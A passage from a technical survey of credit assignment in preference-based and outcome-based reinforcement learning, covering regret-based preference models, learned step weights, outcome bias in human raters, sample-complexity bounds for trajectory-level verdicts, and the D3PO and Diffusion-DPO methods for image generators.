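$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_T)\Big).$$

The formula still includes the summed reward, but now also the values of the clip's first and last states.

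Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is 4 moves away. In clip A, the van drives two cells in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. In clip B, it drives two cells towards the destination. The best possible total from the start is 50 − 4 = 46. Clip A earns −1 and leaves the van 6 moves away, where it can still earn 44, so its regret is 46 − (−1 + 44) = 3. Clip B earns −2 and leaves the van 2 moves away, where it can still earn 48, so its regret is 0.

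| | Clip A: wrong way, with a coin | Clip B: right way, no coin |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −1 | −2 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |
| Chance of preference if people add up rewards | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of preference if people judge by regret | 5% | 95% |

Knox and colleagues tested the two models against people's preferences in a similar delivery game. They taught each participant the rules and rewards, then showed them 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these modestly better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for random guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the recorded choices a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%. Both models leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

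Stronger support comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. Both models produced a nearly optimal driver when they had enough data, but the regret model needed fewer human comparisons. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without it.

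The regret model changes what people are assumed to add up, but it still assumes that they give every step equal weight. It also requires them to recognize the best available move, which is harder in a long proof than on a small map.

The two models make identical predictions when both attempts start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, because the starting values cancel, no reward remains after the end, and only the total rewards differ. Two complete answers to the same question meet these conditions. If the only reward is 1 for a right answer, the summed-reward model assigns it all to the last step, while the advantage model spreads it over the steps that changed the chance of success. People's choices between complete answers can't show which way of dividing the reward is right, however many choices researchers collect.

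### When an advantage passes for a reward

If people judge by regret but the training method assumes that they add up rewards, the network learns advantages, which the method then treats as rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) found that this mistake is often harmless. The best step in each state has an advantage of zero and every other step has a negative advantage, so a policy that maximizes the sum of advantages still picks the best steps. It even learns faster, because each step's reward already reflects its long-term effects.

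Errors in the learned rewards cause the problem. Adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, so the preferences can't determine that amount. If it is too high, some loop in the task may have a positive total reward, and the agent will repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task even when continuing would be better.

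Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small simulated worlds, using artificial preferences that followed the regret model. They compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that simply took the step with the highest learned advantage. The two differed in 75 tests, and in 73 of these the totals of the loops correctly predicted which would do better. Adding zero-reward steps to the training clips after the end of the task reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers argue that the usual training of chatbots avoids the problem because it scores each response separately and never adds up scores over a conversation.

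Mistaking a *value* for a reward can be much worse. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models a judge who counts the rewards in a clip plus the value of its final state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that if such judges compare single steps from the same state, the standard method learns a reward equal to the value plus a constant. In their example, an unpleasant state leads to a large prize, followed by a long wait.

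Suppose the unpleasant state subtracts 1 point per step, the prize adds 100, and the wait lasts about 1,000 steps. The best policy then averages about 0.1 points per step. If the learned reward gives 5 points per step for being next to the prize, an agent can keep collecting them by staying there forever. Under the true reward, that agent loses 1 point per step, the worst possible average.

An advantage would not reward this agent for waiting, since waiting is a worse step than taking the prize. But the reward in Marklund and colleagues' analysis depends only on the state, so the agent gets the same reward for staying in a state as for arriving there. They prove their result for a three-state example and expect similar failures in larger tasks where the agent can stay in a valuable but unrewarding state. Whether crediting a step for what it leads to does harm therefore depends partly on the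 form of the credit.

### Learning which parts counted

Some methods drop the assumption of equal weights and try to learn the weights from the judgments. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues predict a choice between two clips from a weighted sum:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t^1\,\hat r_t^1-\sum_t w_t^2\,\hat r_t^2\Big).$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to moment $t$, so order can matter. The weight $w_t$ depends on the entire clip, including what comes after $t$. The network learns both from the choices alone, without labels for which moments are important.

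Kim and colleagues made the human judgments themselves, with between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset. They then used the learned rewards to train agents on recorded behavior in three kinds of simulated task. The scores below are averages. The robot arm scores are success rates in percent, and the others are normalized so that higher is better.

| Reward used in training | Maze | Walking and hopping | Robot arm |
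|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, current moment only | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Equal weights, with history | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| The task's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The improvement is large in the maze, but it's hard to say how much of it comes from the weights. The agents trained on $\hat r_t$ alone, so the weights affected them only by shaping what the network learned. The baseline with history also used a different kind of network. And Preference Transformer did well with artificial judges that weighted every moment equally, which suggests that some of its advantage comes from something other than the weights.

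Kim and colleagues show examples in which the weights peak at important events, such as a robot turning towards the goal or flipping onto its back. These examples are encouraging but selective evidence of what the weights mean. Systematic evidence would require asking the judges which moments decided their choice, or editing those moments and checking whether the choice changed.

For text, *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides an existing reward model's score among the tokens in proportion to the model's attention weights. These weights control how much each token feeds into the score. The shares add up to 1, so the total for each text is unchanged and the text with the best score remains the best.

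Chan and colleagues compared this division with equal shares and with giving the entire reward at the last token. Equal shares differ from uniform credit, in which every token gets the full score, because when training gives a share at each token, later tokens get no credit for earlier shares.

In writing positive film reviews, the average reward during training was 8.32 with attention-based shares, 7.21 with the reward at the end and 6.60 with equal shares. In dialogue, it was 6.55 with attention-based shares, 6.44 with equal shares and 5.78 with the reward at the end, so most of the gain came from spreading the reward and little from weighting the shares by attention. On summaries, the three methods hardly differed.

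Attention weights are never negative, so every token in a text with a positive score gets positive credit, including a false sentence that lowered the score. *RED* (2024) avoids this by crediting each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is added:

$$\tilde r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{\le t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to token $t$. A harmful token can now get negative credit, and the sum is the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. These differences resemble the advantages in the earlier three-line solution, but they would equal advantages only if the score of a partial text were its true value. *RED* uses the reward model without retraining it, and developers normally train such a model to compare complete responses, so its scores for half a sentence may be poor estimates.

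In both text methods, the division shows how a model predicts people's judgments. That can differ from what people cared about, because two models can predict the same choices from different words. In the film-review task, the score came from a program that classified reviews as positive or negative, not from human preferences between texts.

### Judges who know how it ended

Even step labels collected from people can depend on the outcome, because a person who knows the outcome may judge the steps by it. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. In the classic demonstration, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions in 15 cases, some of which differed only in how the treatment turned out. The students rated the same decision as better when it had turned out well.

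In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The case concerned a 55-year-old man with heart disease. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants rated the decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. When a physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient had made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These differences are about 1.1 and 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as large.

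Most participants thought they should take the outcome into account. But even those who said it should not matter rated the successful decision higher, by about 0.64 standard deviations, with a wide margin of uncertainty (0.21 to 1.08).

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes a version of the same question. The average ratings were 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure, and a later round gave similar results. This comparison isolates the effect of the outcome less well, because the question also varied the stated risk of death between 8% and 2%. According to *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, the effect is smaller but still present when the same person judges both outcomes. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, the effect appeared in all four dilemmas about parents' decisions,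 but its size varied.

These findings matter for the regret model, which assumes that people forgive a good decision with an unlucky result. Knox and colleagues' human evidence from 2022 can't confirm this, because their delivery game involved no chance. Judging by results also loses information. Suppose a safe option pays 0 and a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chance. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. Someone who always prefers the better result ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so we can't tell from these rankings whether the gamble was worth taking.

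**Step labels.** Because of outcome bias, raters who know that an AI's solution failed are likely to mark some of its sound steps too harshly. If they know it succeeded, they may overlook a mistake. Their labels would then partly repeat the verdict on the outcome. In the extreme case, every step would get that verdict, as it does under uniform credit. The experiments above concern doctors and parents, so they don't show how strong the effect is among trained raters who check reasoning or an agent's actions. Clear rules for what counts as an error could reduce it.

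Raters can sometimes reasonably use the outcome to judge a step. The participants in the surgery experiment knew the risk, so they learned almost nothing new about the decision from the patient's death. But when a rater can't fully check a step, a failure is evidence that something went wrong and may prompt a closer look that finds the error. Even so, a developer who combines such labels with the outcome verdict counts some of the same evidence twice. To measure how much the outcome influences raters, a developer could show the same steps to three separate groups, telling one that the attempt succeeded, another that it failed and the third nothing about the outcome.

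In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of a question can change what people judge. They asked some people which path in the delivery game they preferred, others which had better immediate outcomes, and others which reflected better decision-making. With nine people per wording, asking about immediate outcomes moved choices towards summed reward by a small but significant amount. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, either in this game or in a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit.

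Training had a larger effect. Ten people who learned to calculate regret followed it more closely in the same game, but another group trained the same way did not do so in a new game, perhaps because the calculation had tired them. Asking raters to judge the decision and ignore the result may therefore not be enough.

### Seeing the course or only the result

The participants in all these clip experiments watched the behavior itself. People who pick the better of two finished pictures see only the last state of each trajectory, and programs that check answers are likewise given only the last state. A method that learns step weights from these verdicts can identify which steps tend to precede good results, but not which steps the judge approved of, because the judge had no opinion about the steps.

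Chatbot responses fall between these cases. The reader sees every token of the response, so a weight on a sentence could reflect something the reader liked. But if the model reasoned in private before answering, the reader has not judged that reasoning. There is also little evidence on how people weigh the parts of a long interaction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, developers have not yet widely used preferences over multi-turn interactions in training, and their results come from small grid worlds.

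Verdicts from judges who see only the result can still provide a signal when averaged, but to support a claim about a particular step, a judge has to examine that step, preferably before learning how the attempt ended.

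## How many verdicts does it take to tell good steps from bad ones?

The number of verdicts needed depends on how the steps combine into the verdict, whether the recorded trajectories include the steps a better policy would take, and how long a step's effect lasts. It grows as a small power of the number of steps when conditions are favorable, but can double with every added step when they are not.

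Much of the theory concerns *offline* learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of trajectories, each with one verdict, and can't try anything new.

### Fitting step rewards to a total

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a method that does not copy the verdict. They assume that every step has a hidden reward and that the verdict is the sum of these rewards. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards come closest to adding up to the verdicts:

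$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{H}r(s_t,a_t)-R\Big)^2,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. Suppose a trajectory of ten steps has a verdict of 0.8. Uniform credit gives 0.8 to each of the ten steps. The fitted rewards have to total about 0.8, for example 0.5 for one step, 0.3 for another and nothing for the rest. As with the rewards that Christiano and colleagues learned from clips, only many trajectories together can narrow down this division. The learner can then fill in the missing step rewards in other trajectories and apply any training method that needs them.

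Write $J(\pi)$ for the true average total under a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for the average that the fitted rewards predict. Jia and colleagues prove that with $n$ trajectories, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $C(\pi)$ measures coverage. The candidates must include the true reward function, and totals lie between 0 and 1. Quadrupling the number of trajectories halves the error. At the same coverage, a task with twice as many steps needs eight times as many trajectories to reach the same accuracy.

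The theorem shows that the verdicts contain enough information to compare policies, but not that copying the verdict to every step extracts that information, because copying skips the fit that the theorem relies on.

### Coverage

*Coverage* describes how well the data include the states and steps that a new policy would visit. Formally, it is the largest ratio between how often the new policy reaches a state and takes a certain step there and how often the policy behind the data did so:

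$$C(\pi)=\max_{t,s,a}\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_t^{\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

A large $C(\pi)$ means poor coverage. If the new policy makes a certain move in a given position in 40% of games, and the old policy made it in 2%, the ratio is 20. If the old policy never made that move there, the ratio is infinite.

A much stricter measure compares the probabilities of whole trajectories. Suppose the data come from a policy that chooses between two actions by coin toss at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. If the state is the step number, the ratio is 2 for every single step but $2^{20}$, or about a million, for the whole sequence. Many earlier bounds for learning from verdicts depended on the whole-sequence ratio, which the theorem replaces with the single-step ratio.

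### Why the errors cannot hide

The fitted reward could be 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at a later one, and the total would still be right. A new policy that took the first step but avoided the later one would then look better than it is.

The proof rules this out for states that the data visit often. It relies on the *Markov property*: given the current state, what happens next doesn't depend on how the trajectory got there. Suppose many trajectories pass through a state, and the errors before it add up to +0.3 on one route and −0.3 on another. To keep the totals right, the later errors would have to add up to −0.3 after the first route and +0.3 after the second. But both routes lead to the same mixture of continuations, so the later errors can't cancel both earlier ones. Some totals would be wrong, and the reward function would fit the data badly.

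The errors before a well-visited state must add up to nearly the same total on every route to it, and the errors after it must nearly cancel that total. A new policy can recombine pieces of recorded trajectories at such states without making the predicted total much less accurate. It may also visit rare states where the fit is poor, but by the definition of coverage, it visits them at most $C(\pi)$ times as often as the data does.

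The step rewards themselves remain uncertain. If all trajectories pass through one state halfway, lowering the reward before that state by 0.1 and raising the reward after it by 0.1 leaves every total unchanged, so no number of verdicts can distinguish the two reward functions. The theorem therefore justifies using the fit to choose between policies, but not treating a fitted reward as a judgment on a step.

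### States that contain the whole history

The argument works only if different routes can lead to the same state. In token-by-token text generation they never do, because the state contains every token so far. Jia and colleagues point out that the last state therefore contains the whole trajectory, which reduces the favorable coverage measure to the unfavorable one. So in the earlier example of a text whose 1,000 tokens each became 1% more probable, $C(\pi)$ is at least 21,000, although the policies hardly differ at any single token.

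The favorable result is more useful in robotics, where a robot can reach the same position and speed by different movements. Agents may also restore files to the same condition by different routes, but a language-model agent chooses its next action from the whole transcript, which again includes the route it took. In denoising, different routes could in principle lead to the same noisy image, but two runs almost never reach the same one.

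Language models may still learn from far fewer verdicts than the bound suggests, because this measure of coverage ignores similarity between texts, but the theorem would not explain that success.

### What one verdict per trajectory costs

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much the missing step rewards cost when rewards add up. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total can be as high as $H$. The learner wants a policy whose average total is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If coverage is constant, on the order of

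$$\frac{H^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary, up to logarithmic factors. If the shortfall may be a fixed share of the maximum total, $\varepsilon$ grows with $H$, and the requirement grows only as $H^2$. On that same scale, the bound from Jia and colleagues grows as $H^3$.

The hard case is a chain of $H$ steps with two actions at each. One action has a slightly higher reward, but the learner doesn't know which. The verdict is a single noisy label, either 0 or $H$, whose average equals the total reward. With 20 steps and rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, choosing the better action at one step raises the chance of the high label by only 0.2/20, or 0.01.

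To find the better action at step 7, the learner can compare the average verdict of the trajectories that took one action with the average of those that took the other. With $n$ trajectories, the standard error of this comparison is about $1/\sqrt n$. The difference between the actions is 0.01, so it takes 10,000 trajectories just to make the standard error as small as the difference. With 40 steps, it takes 40,000. If each step had its own noisy reward of 0 or 1, the difference would be 0.2, and 25 trajectories would be enough to make the standard error that small.

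The same reasoning gives the general formula. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best total, the learner must detect differences of about $\varepsilon/H$ in the rewards of single steps. Such a difference changes the probability of the high label by about $\varepsilon/H^2$, so detecting it takes about $(H^2/\varepsilon)^2$ trajectories.

Comparing average verdicts in this way amounts to uniform credit, and the same 10,000 verdicts serve all 20 steps at once. In this chain, the method reaches the best possible order of growth, so copying the verdict to every step wastes little of the information it contains. The method needs so many verdicts mainly because there is only one verdict for all the steps.

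Ren and Xie conclude that learning from outcomes alone requires $H$ times as much data as learning from step rewards, because an earlier lower bound for step rewards is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. This compares the worst cases of the two settings. In their own chain the gap is larger, since noisy step rewards would reduce the requirement from order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ to order $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. For 20 steps, that is a 400-fold reduction, from 10,000 to 25.

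Their upper bound requires the data to cover only the best policy, not every policy the learner might choose. The algorithm judges each candidate policy pessimistically, using unfavorable step rewards and values that still fit the data. It therefore won't choose a policy merely because the data contain little about it.

Both groups extend their results to preferences between two trajectories under the Bradley-Terry model. The leading dependence on length and coverage stays the same, but the constants can grow exponentially with the range of scores. A trajectory with a 10-point lead is preferred 99.995% of the time and one with a 12-point lead 99.9994% of the time, so telling these leads apart would take roughly 100,000 comparisons.

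### When every step must succeed

Adding up a score for each step works for a game score or the cost of a delivery route. In a proof, one uncorrected error can make the verdict 0 however good the other steps are. Ren and Xie show that a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories for such all-or-nothing verdicts.

Ren and Xie's hard case works like a combination lock. At each step the learner chooses 0 or 1, and the verdict is 1 only if every choice matches a secret code. The data consist of random attempts. With 20 steps there are 1,048,576 possible codes, and a failed attempt rules out just one of them. They prove that for any learner given up to $2^{H-2}$ attempts, where $H$ is the number of steps, there is some code for which its average success rate is at least one eighth below the best possible. For 20 steps, that limit is 262,144 attempts. With a label on each step, a single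 attempt would reveal the whole code, because if one digit is wrong, the other must be right.

Coverage of single steps is good here, with every ratio equal to 2. That was enough when rewards added up, but it isn't enough for this verdict. The verdict can be written as a sum, with 0 at every step except the last and the full verdict there, but only if the last state records whether any earlier choice was wrong. Random attempts almost never reach the last step without a wrong choice, so the coverage ratio for the error-free last state and the right final choice is again $2^{20}$.

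Ren and Xie measure such losses of information with a coefficient, $\kappa$, which is the largest ratio of how much two candidate reward functions differ on single steps to how much the resulting verdicts differ. In the 20-step lock, two opposite codes disagree about every choice but lead to different verdicts on only two of the million possible attempts, so $\kappa$ is at least 10 million. For some other ways of combining rewards, $\kappa$ is small. If a related coefficient for passing values back from later steps to earlier ones is also small, the number of trajectories needed again grows only as a power of $H$.

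The earlier five-step example also had an all-or-nothing verdict, yet uniform credit easily separated good steps from mistakes because the policy that produced the data already succeeded in about a third of its runs. A policy that always chose well would produce the successful trajectory only about three times as often as this one, and the ratio is similar in the 20-step version. An all-or-nothing verdict is therefore a serious obstacle when the policy is guessing, but a much smaller one when it already succeeds fairly often.

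### Learning by trying things out

A learner that can produce new trajectories doesn't depend on someone else's data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that exploration with one verdict per trajectory can succeed in about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories, times a factor for the complexity of the functions that the learner considers. Totals here lie between 0 and 1. The *coverability* $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the best coverage that any one distribution of data could provide for all the policies under consideration. It is a property of the task and not of a dataset. The bound is within about a factor of $H$ of what a comparable algorithm achieves with step rewards.

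The algorithm finds the most optimistic combination of step rewards and values that fits the verdicts so far, then takes the policy that would be best if that combination were correct. It collects verdicts on trajectories that follow this policy for the first step only, then for the first two steps, and so on, each time switching to a fixed reference policy for the remaining steps.

Fitting the step rewards first and choosing a policy afterwards can fail. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a task has two steps, and only the choice at the second step matters:

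| | Step 1 | Step 2, action A | Step 2, action B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the learner takes only action B, both reward functions fit its verdicts perfectly. If it settles on the wrong function, it rates B above A and never tries A, so more data of the same kind can't correct the error. An optimistic learner that considers both functions has a reason to try A, because A is worth 0.40 under the true one.

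Exploration doesn't always make verdicts enough, even in a task with two steps. Chen and colleagues construct a problem in which the learner chooses one of many directions $a$ in a space with $d$ dimensions, and one hidden direction $v$ is best. Write $\langle a,v\rangle$ for the similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same. The rewards are

$$r_1=\tfrac13\big[1+\langle a,v\rangle+\max(0,\langle a,v\rangle-b)\big],\qquad r_2=\tfrac13\big[1-\langle a,v\rangle\big],$$

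where $b$ is a threshold that no available direction except $v$ itself exceeds.

Either reward alone would guide the search. The second shows how close the chosen direction is to $v$, so the learner can find $v$ from about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. But the two similarity terms cancel in the sum, so the average verdict is 2/3 for every wrong direction, however close it is to $v$, and about 0.78 for the right one. The learner has to try the directions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. In 100 dimensions, the construction allows about 640 million.

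The positive result also holds for this problem, but it guarantees very little. Each direction leads to a different state, so no data distribution can cover them all well, and the coverability equals the number of directions.

### When later steps blur the signal

So far, a step's reward has stayed in the total until the end. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers processes in which later steps gradually wipe out the difference between a good step and a bad one. Examples include production lines and chains of reasoning. Write $\Delta^2$ for the difference that step $t$ makes to the state just after it, measured by a standard statistical distance called the chi-squared divergence. If each later step preserves at most a share $\eta$ of that difference, then at most

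$$\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2$$

is left in the outcome. The share $\eta$ is the *contraction coefficient*. Suppose a state is either good or bad, and each step has a 4% chance of switching it to the other. Then $\eta=(1-2\times0.04)^2$, or about 0.85.

Detecting what is left takes roughly $1/(\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2)$ outcomes. With a budget of $n$ outcomes, a learner can't reliably judge steps further from the end than the *critical horizon*:

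$$H_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

Emadi applies this to a semiconductor process with 50 stages, $\Delta^2=0.2$ and 10,000 test wafers. The numerator is $\ln 2000$, or 7.60. At a contraction of 0.85, the denominator is 0.1625 and the horizon is about 47 steps, so the first three stages lie beyond it. At a contraction of 0.90, the denominator is 0.1054 and the horizon is about 72 steps, which is longer than the whole process.

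The number of wafers needed can be only slightly beyond what is available, or far beyond it. With 10,000 wafers available, judging the first stage would take about 14,400 at 0.85 and almost 200 million at 0.70. Emadi concludes that final testing is sufficient at 0.90, but the general theorem doesn't prove this. It sets an upper limit on how much of the signal can survive, and the actual signal may be weaker. The theorem therefore rules out detecting a stage beyond the horizon, without guaranteeing that a stage within it is detectable.

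**Parallel rollouts.** Running several continuations from the same starting point increases the number of verdicts, but if the verdicts are correlated, each adds less information. For $W$ rollouts with correlation $\rho$, the effective number is

$$W_{\text{eff}}=\frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho},$$

which never exceeds $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, 10 rollouts are worth 3.6 independent ones, and 500 are worth 5. In the formula for the horizon, this number multiplies $n$ inside the logarithm. A fivefold increase adds about 10 steps at a contraction of 0.85, which would bring all 50 stages within the horizon, but in a process with 500 stages it would make little difference.

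The cap matters when researchers judge a type of step across many starting points, because continuations of the same text share its peculiarities. Emadi also states the cap for rollouts from one exact state, but there it applies only if the rollouts share randomness or influence one another. Independent rollouts have uncorrelated verdicts, so adding more keeps improving the estimate of that state's value.

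### Why the bounds disagree

The optimistic and pessimistic results rest on different assumptions:

| Result | How the verdict arises | Main condition | Number of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and Xie, sums | Step rewards add up | Data cover single steps well | Order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, with totals from 0 to $H$ |
| Ren and Xie, all-or-nothing | Every step must succeed | Random data almost never succeed | Order $2^H$ |
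| Chen and colleagues, exploration | Step rewards add up | Coverability is low | Order $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$, with totals from 0 to 1 |
| Chen and colleagues, two steps | Informative parts of the rewards cancel | There are exponentially many options | Exponential in $d$ |
| Emadi | Only the final state counts | Later steps blur earlier differences | Order $(1/\eta)^{H-t}$ to judge step $t$ |

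Emadi attributes the conflict with Jia and colleagues' theorem to coverage, which in Emadi's setting gets exponentially worse as the process gets longer. That explanation fits text whose state contains the whole history, but it can't be the full one. In the example with two states and a 4% chance of switching, both states can stay common at every step, so that coverage is good, and the signal from an early step still fades.

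The two papers also have different goals. Jia and colleagues want to predict how well a policy will do on average, whereas Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was good or bad. In the 50-stage process at a contraction of 0.85, a first-stage fault with $\Delta^2=0.2$ changes the pass rate by less than half a percentage point, so a learner that misses it loses almost nothing in the average verdict. But relying on the outcome could badly mislead someone who needs to know whether the first stage works properly, or whether an early line of a proof is sound.

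When rewards add up, each one stays in the total instead of fading in this way, but the learner must detect it amid the noise of the whole verdict. The number of verdicts needed therefore grows as a power of the length when coverage is good.

### Checks along the way

A judge can also examine the work before the end. Emadi shows that this helps because a step's effect then only has to remain detectable until the next check. If the signal fades evenly, equally spaced checks are best in the worst case. With $m$ checks, the longest gap is then $H/(m+1)$ steps, rounded up. In the 50-stage process at a contraction of 0.85, one check in the middle reduces the number of wafers needed for the hardest stage from about 14,400 to about 290.

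If some steps blur the signal more than others, the developer should place each check as late as the available data allow, then start counting the loss again from there. A step that halves the signal weakens it about as much as four steps that each multiply it by 0.85, so checks will be closer together where the signal fades fastest. The number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process. Otherwise, the number of trajectories needed will grow faster than any fixed power of that length.

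The calculation assumes that a check can detect the difference between good and bad steps. A test that passes any half-finished program that runs, for example, would do little to identify a mistaken design decision.

Developers who collect step labels must also decide how to combine them. If a model gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it averages 99 correct steps, but the chance that all 100 are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. Emadi therefore argues that adding up step labels optimizes the wrong quantity when a single error spoils the result.

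The example alone doesn't establish this, because raising the 0.99 would improve both measures. They conflict when a model can improve one while making the other worse. A model that always makes exactly one mistake in 100 steps averages 99 correct steps and never succeeds. Another might get every step right in half its attempts and make ten mistakes in the rest. It succeeds half the time but averages only 95 correct steps, so it scores lower than the first model on the sum of step labels.

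When a model is trained directly on the chance that every step is right, the gradient contains the factor $p^{H-1}$, where $H$ is the number of independent steps and $p$ is the probability that each is right. This factor is about 0.006 for 100 steps at 95% accuracy, so a weak model learns very slowly. Emadi proposes starting with the sum and shifting weight to the all-steps-right objective as the model improves.

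## Does the better of two finished images come from better denoising steps?

If two images start from the same noise, the better one is better because of the combined effect of its denoising steps, but many of its individual steps may be no better than the corresponding steps in the other image. Developers have trained image generators well by giving every step the same label, and researchers disagree about which steps deserve more credit.

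### D3PO: one choice for twenty updates

D3PO, a 2023 method by Yang and colleagues, learns from choices between finished pictures. It uses the stepwise loss introduced earlier to apply one choice to all 20 pairs of updates. If the person calls a tie, that pair of pictures has no effect. Here $x_{20}$ is the starting noise and $x_0$ is the finished picture, so each update leads from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$. The preferred sequence is marked $w$ and the rejected one $l$.

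Yang and colleagues first derive the stepwise loss for the opening update, where both sequences share the same noise. They replace the total reward of a sequence with the Q-function of its first step, and prove that this hardly changes the predicted preference if the result varies little after that step. This is a demanding condition, because 19 random updates still follow.

Training on the opening update alone would also waste most of each sequence. They therefore extended the loss to all 20 updates by assuming that each update in the preferred sequence is better than its counterpart in the other sequence.

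D3PO worked well in the paper's tests. In one set, the person's judgment was replaced by a score based on either the picture's file size (with small or large files as the goal) or its predicted attractiveness. D3PO learned only which of two pictures scored higher, yet it did almost as well as three methods that learned from the scores themselves. At least one of those, the method of Black and colleagues, also credits every step equally, multiplying each by the final score. The near tie shows that rankings can replace scores, but it doesn't test uniform credit against a better way of assigning credit.

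Other tests used human judgments. For the prompt "1 hand", the model made seven pictures from the same starting noise, and people marked the deformed ones. The share of normal hands rose over five rounds of 1,000 pictures, though some deformities remained. With a model that draws anime characters, the share of deformed figures fell sharply and then levelled off. In a safety test with suggestive prompts, the model consistently produced safe pictures after ten rounds.

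Yang and colleagues also trained on choices about which picture matched its prompt better. Five raters then compared the results of four models on each of 300 prompts:

| Model | CLIP score (match to prompt) | ImageReward score (predicted preference) | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.7 | 0.04 | 14.7% |
| Trained on preferred pictures only | 31.0 | 0.08 | 11.0% |
| Trained on pictures weighted by a reward model | 31.5 | 0.17 | 18.7% |
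| D3PO | 31.9 | 0.27 | 55.7% |

The four shares add up to about 100%, so a model no better than the others would get 25%. Training only on preferred pictures did no better with the raters than no training, which suggests that the rejected pictures provided much of the useful information. But all these tests compare whole methods, and none compares D3PO with a version that gives different steps different amounts of credit.

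### Diffusion-DPO: noise added to finished pictures

Bram Wallace and colleagues proposed Diffusion-DPO in the same year. It learns from an existing collection of picture pairs and needs no record of how a model made them. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, set out the procedure. Training picks a noise level $t$ at random, adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ to each finished picture up to that level, and asks the model to predict the noise. It then measures how much better the model predicts than the frozen reference:

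$$r_t(x_0)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2.$$

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta T\lambda(t)\,[r_t(x_0^w)-r_t(x_0^l)]\big)\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of noise levels and $\lambda(t)$ is a weight that developers usually keep constant. Lowering the loss makes the model better at restoring the preferred picture than the rejected one, compared with the reference.

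The human preference only determines which picture is $x_0^w$ and which is $x_0^l$. The noisy versions are not the states the pictures passed through when a model generated them. The label therefore sets which picture training steers the model toward, whereas D3PO uses it to rate updates that a model actually made.

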